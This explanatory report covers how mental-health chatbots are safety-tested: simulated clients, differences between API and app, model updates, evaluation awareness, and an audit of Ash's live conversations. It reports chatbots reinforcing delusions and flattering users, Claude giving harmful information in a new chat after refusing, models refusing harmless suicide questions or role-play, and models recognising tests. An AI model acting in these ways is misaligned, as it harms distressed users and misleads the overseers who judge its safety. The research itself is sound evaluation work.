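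All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted when refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of ten refusals. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

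It is hard to say which model did best. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the client's safety in nearly every reply while the client was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral and, once the subject had changed, almost never asked about safety. A counsellor would probably want to know why the client didn't want to call anyone, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked why.

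Nepal and colleagues note that evaluation frameworks such as VERA-MH score whether a chatbot recognises the risk and directs the client to help, but don't specify what it should do if the client refuses. By those criteria alone, all 17 chatbots would have looked nearly perfect. The script is limited because the client refuses in the same words every time and never explains or softens the refusal. But refusals are common in real life, and a simulated client may not refuse unless the researcher instructs it to.

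### Simulated depression and real depression

The psychologists who worked on MindEval noticed that its simulated clients shared very openly and consistently accepted suggestions. One called them "too easy to work with". A loose prompt also led the model to turn the profile into a caricature, such as a lawyer traumatised by an old case who sounded ominous all the time, but a strict prompt made the clients all alike.

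*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences for depression. The researchers took real conversations between people with depression and a human supporter, and had language models play each client from that client's profile. They tested seven models and two established methods of instructing a simulated client, then compared the simulated conversations with the originals.

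| | Real clients | Simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319, depending on the set-up |
| Describing the problem without much reflection | More than 40% still do so throughout the first 16 turns | Most move on by about turn 3 |
| Emotional course | Mixed, with slow changes | Fear and sadness, then trust and hope by about turn 5 |
| Messages with no clear emotion | Roughly 25–50% at any turn | Almost none after the first turn |
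| Vocabulary | Repetitive, and differs a lot between people | Varied, and much the same in every client |

Larger models did not reliably do better, and how the models were instructed mattered more than which model was used. Hoang and colleagues suggest that capable models write too well to sound depressed. The real clients were talking to people, while the simulated clients were talking to a language model in the role of therapist. That model may have hurried them towards solutions, which could also explain some of their rapid progress.

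The exhausted choir client wrote, "I get home from work and just can't face it." A typical simulated client with the same profile would write a paragraph about having lost interest in things that used to matter, and might add that it could be depression. The tested system would then not have a chance to make the mistake about the other singers.

These findings seem to conflict with SIM-VAIL, where doctors gave 80% of the client's messages one of the top two marks for realism. But the doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, and each message can be plausible by itself even if no real person would get from the first to the fifth so quickly. Pombal and colleagues found that what their simulated clients wrote was fairly similar to text written by people, but those people were psychologists pretending to be clients.

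### Which way the errors go

Some of these flaws make a system look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

| The stand-in client... | Seen in | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| States feelings and problems openly | Hoang and colleagues | Looks too safe, because there is little to detect |
| Accepts suggestions | Pombal and colleagues | Looks too safe, because the system never has to handle a refusal |
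| Feels better within a few turns | Hoang and colleagues | Looks too safe, especially late in the conversation |
| Resembles all the other clients | Hoang and colleagues | Looks more certain than it is, and unusual failures stay hidden |
| Tries to cause a failure | Weilnhammer and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues | Looks too dangerous for ordinary clients |
| Can't respond to a good reply | Sterna and colleagues | Looks too dangerous if the system would have calmed the client |
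| Leaves after 10 to 20 turns | Most of these tests | Looks too safe for clients who keep coming back |

SIM-VAIL's simulated clients push harder than most people would, and they are also more articulate than most people in a crisis. We can't assume that these errors cancel out. The pushing probably has more effect on how often the chatbots fail, so the measured failure rates are likely to be too high for ordinary clients. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", meaning a minimum. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure, since real clients will find some that the 30 profiles did not, but it seems wrong for the failure rate.

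Simulated conversations can be much shorter than real ones. One reviewer of SIM-VAIL pointed out that some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that extending the conversations that had stopped early to turn 10 made almost no difference, but this doesn't show what would happen by turn 500.

Language models' refusals to play some roles also limit these tests. Pombal and colleagues first wanted to score how models handled a crisis, but the models either responded safely every time or refused to take part. They dropped the criterion and excluded clients at imminent risk. A MindEval score therefore doesn't measure how a model handles suicide risk, which a developer would need to test separately.

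When choosing between two systems, flaws in the test clients matter less if they affect both systems equally. The ranking goes wrong when one system is better with the kinds of clients who are missing from the test. For example, a system that is good at drawing out people who write six words at a time wouldn't score any higher for it in a test where every client writes a hundred.

### Training the client on real conversations

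A developer can train a model on what clients wrote instead of describing a client to a general model. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues did this in *DIAL* (2025), using up to 160,000 anonymised sessions from Ash. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the client's next message from the conversation so far and notes about the client. With this training alone, the model's wording was too repetitive, so they added a second model, the discriminator, which reads a session and estimates after each client message how likely the client is to be real.

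The simulated client earns a reward for each message according to how it changes that estimate. If pₜ is the estimated probability that the client is real after message t, the reward is

rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

Suppose the discriminator's estimate is 50%, and a long, insightful message about childhood lowers it to 20%. The reward is log(0.25) − log(1) ≈ −1.39. The software picks the two messages with the lowest rewards, generates eight alternatives for each, and trains the simulated client to prefer the most convincing one. Then it trains a new discriminator on the improved client and repeats the process. After Zhu and colleagues had done this three times, the discriminator was much less able to tell the simulated clients from real ones.

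They also checked whether simulated clients bring out the same failures as real ones, which matters more for a safety test than whether they sound real. An LLM judge checked both kinds of conversation for a list of known problems. The best simulated client produced a similar mix of problems to real use, and the failure rates correlated strongly. It was also sometimes negative or resistant, unlike general models playing a client from a description.

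This is the most promising answer to the realism problem so far, but the simulated failure rates could still be wrong despite the strong correlation. If every failure were half as common in simulation as in real use, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would underestimate failure rates by a factor of two. Zhu and colleagues also worked with Slingshot AI's own users and product, so the simulated client is modelled on how people who chose Ash respond to Ash. How it would respond to a blunter system is partly guesswork, and a rival without 160,000 sessions could not easily build its own.

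### Scoring the course of a conversation

A single score for a conversation can hide the order of events. Suppose higher scores are worse, and two systems each give eight replies that score 1 and two that score 9. Both average 2.6, but one might give its two bad replies first and recover with eight good ones, while the other gives the bad replies last, so the client leaves with the worst advice of the conversation.

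Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore grouped their 810 conversations by how the scores changed over time. Concern stayed low in one group, rose gradually in another, jumped after the first turn and stayed high in a third, and rose and then fell in the fourth. These groups shouldn't be taken as distinct types, because they scored 0.32 on a measure of separation where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 that they are fully distinct. Many conversations must therefore lie between groups.

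Scoring each turn may not change chatbot rankings much, since a conversation's average turn score correlated with the judge's overall score at 0.87. Turn scores are more useful for deciding what to fix. A system that fails in the first turn needs better handling of the opening message, while one that fails at turn 8 may need a check that covers the whole history. The turn at which the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study first failed is useful in a similar way, and it showed a difference between the two kinds of pressure that the breach rate did not.

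SIM-VAIL gave its turn-by-turn judge only one client message and one reply at a time. This kept a bad start from affecting later scores, but some harm is only visible in context. For example, "I'm always here for you" seems kind on its own but is more worrying if the client has already said that they no longer see their friends.

Long conversations are also expensive to run and score. A developer could run a few dozen of them alongside many short ones and check whether both rank the systems in the same order. If they did, the developer could use only the short test for routine updates. If a system did well for ten turns but badly after forty, the developer would know not to rely on the short test for that system.

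None of this shows whether a client would feel better or worse. In TherapyProbe, each simulated client has a distress level between 0 and 1, which rises after a dismissive reply and falls after an empathic one. That rule is a reasonable guess about people, but a test built on it can't be evidence that empathic replies reduce distress. The rule might even reward the wrong replies, because Chandra and colleagues found that clients could become more hopeless while receiving warm replies that only validated their feelings. Real clients may also write "thanks, that helps" and close the app feeling no different. No simulated client can show whether real clients get better, and Pombal and colleagues accept that their scores are a proxy for that improvement.

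## How does the tested model differ from the product a client uses?

Researchers usually test a model by connecting to it directly through a developer interface (API), which leaves out much of what the app adds. If the tested system differed from the one in the app, the result would be misleading even if the simulated client behaved exactly like a person.

### The same model with and without its system prompt

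Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results for the multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm both without a system prompt and with the one claude.ai uses.

| Model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |

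Sonnet 4.6 ranked first of the four models without the prompt and last with it, while Fable 5 moved from last to first. The margins of error run from 6 to 14 points, so neither ranking is certain. But the prompt raised Fable 5's score by 38 points and Sonnet 4.6's by only 8, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. On single messages, all four models scored above 98% with or without the prompt, so testing only single messages would have made the prompt seem to hardly matter.

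The prompt corrected some faults. Without it, Sonnet 5 sometimes gave details relevant to a suicide method several turns after the client had mentioned a distressing event, such as losing a job. The prompt did less to stop Sonnet 5 from introducing a diagnosis, usually depression, that the client had never mentioned.

A system prompt can also make a model less safe. In the multi-turn test on child safety, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 92% of conversations without the prompt and 85% with it. Anthropic noticed that the claude.ai prompt sometimes makes its models more permissive when a user presents a request as fiction.

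A counselling service that builds on Claude through the developer interface must write its own prompt, so neither column describes what its clients will get. Anthropic advises these developers to use wording similar to its own if their users could be in distress.

### ChatGPT on the web and through the developer interface

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the app and the developer interface directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They sent the same 14 opening messages to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both, which started 56 conversations. The messages were about conspiracies, pseudo-science and experiences that suggest mania or psychosis. A language model called Kimi K2 then played a trusting client for 20 turns in each conversation. For the app, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants marked every reply for eight behaviours and scored the strength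 of each instance from 1 to 3.

| Average points per reply | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the client to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

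GPT-4o was much worse through the developer interface than in the app. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app, but that difference is small compared with the variation between conversations and could be due to chance.

A researcher who tested only through the developer interface would have greatly overestimated how much the app improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the developer interface but only 3.3 in the app. Protective behaviour rose 17-fold through the interface and by about a third in the app.

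Only the opening messages were identical, because Kimi K2 wrote the rest in response to each reply, so some of the gap could come from conversations that went in different directions. But for GPT-4o, the gap in escalation and delusion reinforcement was there from the start and had closed after turn 15. Whatever made GPT-4o safer in the app seems to have worn off as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that ChatGPT recommended professional help early in a conversation, then began to escalate rapidly at around turn 7.

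OpenAI's documentation describes the GPT-5 version that Kirgis and colleagues used as the one currently running in ChatGPT, so the underlying models should have been the same. However, Kirgis and colleagues reached it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, their study of how chatbots rate pseudo-science, because the scores they got through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those they got directly. OpenRouter may explain a little of the gap for GPT-4o, but probably not most of it.

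### More sycophancy in the app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same single messages to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface (API) and the chatbot interface, with memory switched off. Scores on nine benchmarks averaged 3.4 points higher through the developer interface. The ranking of the systems on a benchmark also often changed between interfaces, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

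Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, but one measures sycophancy. It uses forum posts in which people describe a conflict, and a second version of each post that reverses who was in the wrong. The score depends on how often the model sides with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the app. In Anthropic's sycophancy replays, run without a system prompt, Haiku 4.5 had done best of the three models. A client who describes a quarrel with their partner may therefore get much more uncritical support in the app than the replay result suggests.

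*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and got less hostile answers through the developer interface.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps by adding publicly circulated copies of their system prompts to the developer interface. The average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Anthropic's prompt made far more difference in conversations about suicide, presumably because it contains instructions on that subject and few that would help with maths. The copies may also have been incomplete or out of date. The five systems in this check did not include Haiku 4.5, so its sycophancy in the app remains unexplained.

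### Crisis banners and rerouting

Some of a product's safeguards are outside the model's reply. When a safety classifier on claude.ai detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a banner directs the client to a helpline or a trained professional. A test that grades only the reply may fail it for not including a helpline, even though the client would have seen one on the screen. This makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

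It is hard to say how much the banner helps, because Anthropic's December 2025 description doesn't give the share of at-risk conversations the classifier catches or the share of clients who follow the banner's advice. The banner also can't undo a reply that contains dangerous details.

OpenAI can change which model replies. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. They found no indication that this happens through the developer interface. A client who had selected GPT-4o might therefore have received a safer model's replies at the most dangerous moments, in which case a test of GPT-4o alone would understate the app's safety. Kirgis and colleagues found that the app's advantage over the developer interface for GPT-4o shrank as the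 conversations became more alarming. Rerouting could explain some of that advantage, but it should have made the advantage grow.

The quality of a chatbot's replies can also depend on whether the client pays. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians rated replies from ChatGPT's web app to messages containing psychotic symptoms, and the free version did worse. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports the researchers' concern that people at risk of psychosis are more often poor and may have access only to that version. The headline's ratio doesn't show how often the free version failed, but a test of a paid version would have overstated the safety of what many clients use.

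### Memory and age checks in real accounts

Account memory and age checks are hard to examine without an account. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, used free and paid accounts in January and February 2026. Its testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds and tried the app with memory on and off. They gave false ages to open the accounts because claude.ai is for adults only.

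Claude did well within a single conversation. It showed a panel for calling or texting a crisis line, persisted when testers changed the subject, and took earlier signs of distress into account when a later question seemed harmless. Much of this protection disappeared in a new chat. When testers disclosed suicidal thoughts and then asked about harmful substances, Claude refused to answer, but it gave them detailed information when they asked again in a new chat. Turning memory on did not reliably prevent this, and testers could delete what Claude had stored about them.

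A test that covers only one conversation would overstate Claude's safety for a client who returns the next day. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's safety summaries to address this problem. Memory can also make a product less safe, because stored profiles can make a model more agreeable. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory helps reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this because they used temporary chats to keep their conversations separate.

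A warm persona may have a similar effect. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend if the user wanted. Anthropic believes there is some trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy, so a model tested with neutral instructions may look safer than the same model acting as a friend. None of these comparisons varied the persona, so they don't show how large that effect is.

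The age checks worked only some of the time. Claude often asked testers their age before discussing mental health, and it treated those who avoided the question as teenagers. But similar messages did not always trigger the check, and starting a new chat reset it. Claude also kept talking to testers despite substantial evidence that they were under 18. Anthropic's stated policy is to flag users who give an age under 18 and disable the accounts of confirmed minors, but this may not help with teenagers who never state their age. A test of the bare model measures neither the extra caution that a successful check produces nor how many teenagers the checks miss.

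A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist ran a smaller test of this kind by role-playing patients on the free version of ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, ChatGPT often encouraged delusional beliefs, including one tester's claim to be "the next Einstein".

Tests like these show what can go wrong in an app, but they are a poor basis for comparing products because testers choose their messages as they go. DelusionEval uses fixed excerpts, which allow a fairer comparison but could not have revealed that Claude answers a question in a new chat after refusing to answer it in the previous one.

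### When the model changes after the test

Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with mid-August results from another benchmark, Spiral-Bench. Both tests used the same opening messages, the developer interface and the same model name. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but by early October it showed much more protective than harmful behaviour.

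The likely explanation is an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI reported that the model's score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a set of deliberately difficult conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A score of 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not publish the new scores until 27 October, so anyone relying on the August results in mid-October would have thought ChatGPT far more dangerous than it was.

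An app can also change while the developer interface stays the same. Scarso and colleagues asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version's ratings ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they averaged 71 and hardly varied. Ratings through the developer interface averaged about 25 both times. Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation. The test had little to do with counselling, but a similar change could affect how an app responds to a delusion. A researcher who retested only the developer interface would not notice it.

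A model's behaviour also changes after release. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of bad behaviour in ChatGPT, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. The largest changes, however, came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the variation while a model was in use.

### Does the model recognise the test?

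Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. If the model is more careful as a result, its score will overstate how safely it responds to clients.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.12% of replayed ones. For traditional tests, many of them synthetic, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model could often recognise these by their format, for example when a question looked like part of an exam. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

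A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it during the conversation. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a test of its behaviour in 26.8% of scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect tests can differ substantially from how much its behaviour changes in them.

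None of OpenAI's test sets concerned mental health, and there seems to be no published figure for how often models recognise a simulated client or a scripted crisis. They may well do so often, because simulated clients write much longer messages than real ones and recover unusually fast. Testing through the app wouldn't solve this problem, because the client's messages can still be simulated. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants typed into the real ChatGPT, but Kimi K2 wrote the messages.

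In a mental health test, suspecting that the conversation isn't real could also make a model either more or less cautious. A model that recognises a safety test might offer a helpline sooner than it would to a real client. If it takes the conversation for role-play, it might go along with a delusion it would otherwise question. Researchers could easily measure recognition by giving a model simulated and real support conversations and asking which are tests, as Williams and colleagues did. To find out whether recognition changes the replies, they would need to vary the signs of a test while keeping the client's problem the same.

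### Testing the model or testing the product

Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without a system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. This is useful because system prompts can change quickly. If a model handles suicidal clients well only because of one paragraph in its prompt, the developer should know that before anyone edits the paragraph. Testing without a prompt also lets researchers compare models under the same conditions and repeat the test later, provided the same version is still available.

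Products are much harder to test than models. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours, and they warn that a platform's terms may forbid automated use of its app. They also could not confirm which version of a model had replied. When an app's score changes, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model, the prompt or something else caused it.

Clients never use the model on its own, and Fable 5's two scores suggest that the rest of the product can matter more than the choice of model. A counselling service choosing a model would have to test the candidates with its own prompt, memory and safety classifier.

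A test of the product should carry more weight than a test of the bare model when the claim is about what happens to clients, even if the product test is smaller. A developer could run thousands of conversations with the bare model and repeat a sample of them in the finished product, including some long ones and some that continue in a new chat. If the results differed, the developer could add the product's parts to the bare model one at a time to find which was responsible.

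Outside researchers can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude because they don't control those parts. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer a developer interface that reproduces the app as closely as possible. OpenAI's own forecasts had a similar problem, probably because Williams and colleagues generated replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's. OpenAI has since corrected the mismatch.

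## How safe are these systems in live conversations?

There is little public evidence about safety in live use because the companies hold the conversations and seldom publish anything about them. One of the largest published checks is an audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's purpose-built system. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 real conversations and looked for clients who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but received no crisis resources, such as the US crisis line number, 988.

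### Two layers of protection in Ash

The first layer is the conversational model that writes Ash's replies. Slingshot AI trained it on de-identified psychotherapy data and expert annotations, partly so that it would detect risk and direct the client to outside help in wording it generates itself.

The second layer is a safety classifier that reads the client's messages but not the model's replies. A fast first stage flags every message that might concern suicide or self-harm, which produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to filter out the false alarms. If this second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash's replies get closer safety monitoring for up to five turns.

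The two layers work independently, so a client who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner while the model continues the conversation. The model can also detect something the classifier misses. One client had explained a private code that used shapes for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. When the client later used only the code, the classifier did not react, but the model interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources, presumably because the explanation was still in its history or notes. A product that trimmed its history early might have missed the warning, and few testers would have thought to include such a code.

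### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge read each one four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December a conversation needed three flags.

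| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk. Even if all 456 conversations it caught were real cases, it missed about 15% of the real cases among those the judge flagged. The conversational model made up for nearly all of these misses.

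All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the client used the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the client to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the client out of self-harm without mentioning any resources, though the client had received some a week earlier and received some again three days later. That client left feedback saying the urge had gone away.

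The third client may have been better served than some who received a helpline number. The audit records whether crisis resources appeared, so it would count a conversation as a success even if Ash gave the number and then handled the client's refusal badly. Nepal and colleagues found large differences between chatbots in how they handled such refusals. The audit also covers only suicide and self-harm, so it would not show whether Ash had reinforced a delusion or misread an exhausted client as afraid of other people.

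### What 3 in 800 measures

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Those 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk, and exclude the 19,200 that the judge did not flag. The rate therefore does not measure the share of all conversations that went wrong, or the share of at-risk clients who received no resources.

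| Three failures as a share of... | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | Failures in the whole sample, if the judge missed none |
| The 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% | Failures in a mixture of real cases and false alarms |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often the model also failed when the classifier had failed |

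In their methods, Stamatis and colleagues define their rate as covering confirmed cases that the judge flagged and the classifier missed. By that definition it should be 3.75%, about ten times the 0.38% they report. This would still be a fairly good result for a backup, but 0.38% is not the chance that a suicidal client gets no help.

None of these rates accounts for failures that the judge missed. The judge and the conversational model are both language models, so they could well miss the same veiled remark. If the classifier missed it too, no psychologist would see the conversation.

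### The rule of three and the random sample

To look for such cases, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without telling them what the judge or classifier had decided. The clinicians found six conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the model had given crisis resources in all six.

As with Woebot's generated replies, a sample without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share p of all conversations were failures, the chance of finding none in 600 would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

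(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

600 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%. The same steps give 3/n for any sample of n cases without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.5% of all conversations in this population are failures. This offers limited reassurance because only about 1% of conversations involved a risk. If 0.5% of all conversations were failures, roughly half of the at-risk clients would be getting no crisis resources.

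We can also calculate a limit from the six at-risk conversations alone. If a share q of at-risk clients received no resources, the chance of seeing no failure in six conversations would be (1 − q)⁶, which falls to 5% when q is about 39%. The rule of three would give 50%, but it is inaccurate for such small samples. The random sample alone therefore can't rule out that more than a third of at-risk clients received nothing. To lower the limit from 39% to 5%, clinicians would need about 60 at-risk conversations without a failure, which would take around 6,000 random conversations at the same prevalence.

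The judge flagged all six cases, but six are too few to show how good it is. The 95% interval for the share of real cases it catches runs from 54% to 100%. Using the lower end, Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained at most about 5.5 failures instead of three. This estimate assumes that the model fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it catches. That is doubtful if the model and the judge have trouble with the same veiled remarks.

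Ash's true failure rate is probably well below these upper limits, because the model gave resources in 77 of the 80 harder cases that the classifier missed. But the audit covered only clients who agreed to share their data for research, and they may trust Ash more or be less distressed than those who declined. It also left out conversations with fewer than three messages, which could exclude someone who wrote once, got a poor reply and left.

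Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company has funded a fifth author's research. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are private for good reason. An independent team could still repeat the review under a confidentiality agreement.

### The same model on published benchmarks

Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published safety tests on Ash and several general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. They tested Ash's conversational model without the classifier, the banner or a system prompt, so these tests cover less of the product than the audit does.

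Every model responded safely nearly 100% of the time on two of the tests, so those tests could no longer show which models are safer. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, and the other of repeated attempts to talk a model into giving dangerous information. Such tests can still catch a serious fault in a new version, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence of safety in live use.

The third test, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, covers self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave harmful replies in 6.2% of attempts, compared with 17.2% for DeepSeek V3, the best of the other models, and 52% for GPT-5.1. When the tester added a harmless-sounding reason for asking, Ash's rate doubled to 12.3%. On suicide and self-harm alone, the rate rose from 0.4% to 10%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash.

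The audit can't confirm these percentages because the benchmark counts replies that contain harmful material, while the audit counts conversations without crisis resources. To compare the two, Slingshot AI would have to apply the benchmark's criteria to live conversations.

The fourth test measures how directly a model answers 30 questions about suicide, from harmless to very dangerous. Ash hardly ever answered the dangerous ones, but it also avoided most of the harmless ones. It never gave the average age of people who die by suicide. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of attempts, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

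In the audit, Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of 80 difficult cases, although that last result might suggest it would withhold help from suicidal clients. The two results are compatible because an indirect reply can still include a helpline, and a client's conversation gives the model far more information than a single question does. Stamatis and colleagues caution that directness is not a measure of safety. A model that refused to discuss suicide at all would look careful on the dangerous questions but be of little use to a client who wanted to talk about it.

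### How often signs of risk appear in ChatGPT

OpenAI has not published an audit like this for ChatGPT, but *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's October 2025 estimates of how many conversations show signs of risk.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
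| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If OpenAI's earlier percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI gave no new percentages in that update or in its May 2026 account of safety summaries. In November 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot use by people with serious mental health problems, still cited the 0.15% estimate for suicidal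 planning or intent.

Rare signs are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 100 in a million messages show signs of mania, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other messages. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged messages would actually show signs of mania. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

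The definition of a mental health conversation matters just as much. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that published estimates may differ so sharply because they count different things. The medical information service epocrates reports an analysis that applied two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, using the same classifier. Conversations in which a real person sought help for a psychological problem made up 0.21% of the total, while those with any mental health content made up 4.90%.

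Signs of risk seem to be much more common in a purpose-built system than in ChatGPT. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of the randomly selected Ash conversations, while OpenAI estimates that they appear in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. The gap is smaller than it looks because a conversation contains many messages. Still, a support service shouldn't use ChatGPT's rates to decide how many crises to prepare for.

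### Why hard-test errors are not traffic errors

None of these estimates measures how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone at risk, and OpenAI's published error rates come from deliberately difficult tests. In October 2025, GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's standards 9% of the time in a test using more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm.

About 500 in a million ordinary messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. At the test's 9% failure rate, about 45 of those would get inadequate replies. The true number is probably lower, because most of the 500 would be easier to answer than the test cases, but it could be higher if real clients express themselves in ways the test doesn't cover. OpenAI has not published the error rate in live use, so the true number is unknown.

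It has published estimates of how much that rate fell after the October update, which allows a comparison with the improvement on the tests.

| Area | Test errors before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

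For suicide and self-harm, the improvement on the test was close to the improvement in live use, though the live figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI added. In the other two areas, the improvement was smaller in live use than on the tests. After the update, 11% of the original errors remained on the test for psychosis and mania, compared with about 35% in live traffic. This may be because developers make the most progress on the kinds of cases they test.

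All these figures depend on what counts as an error. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. A reply that falls short of OpenAI's standards may also be clumsy rather than harmful, so even a published error rate for live conversations would not measure how often replies cause harm.

### Chat logs from people who were harmed
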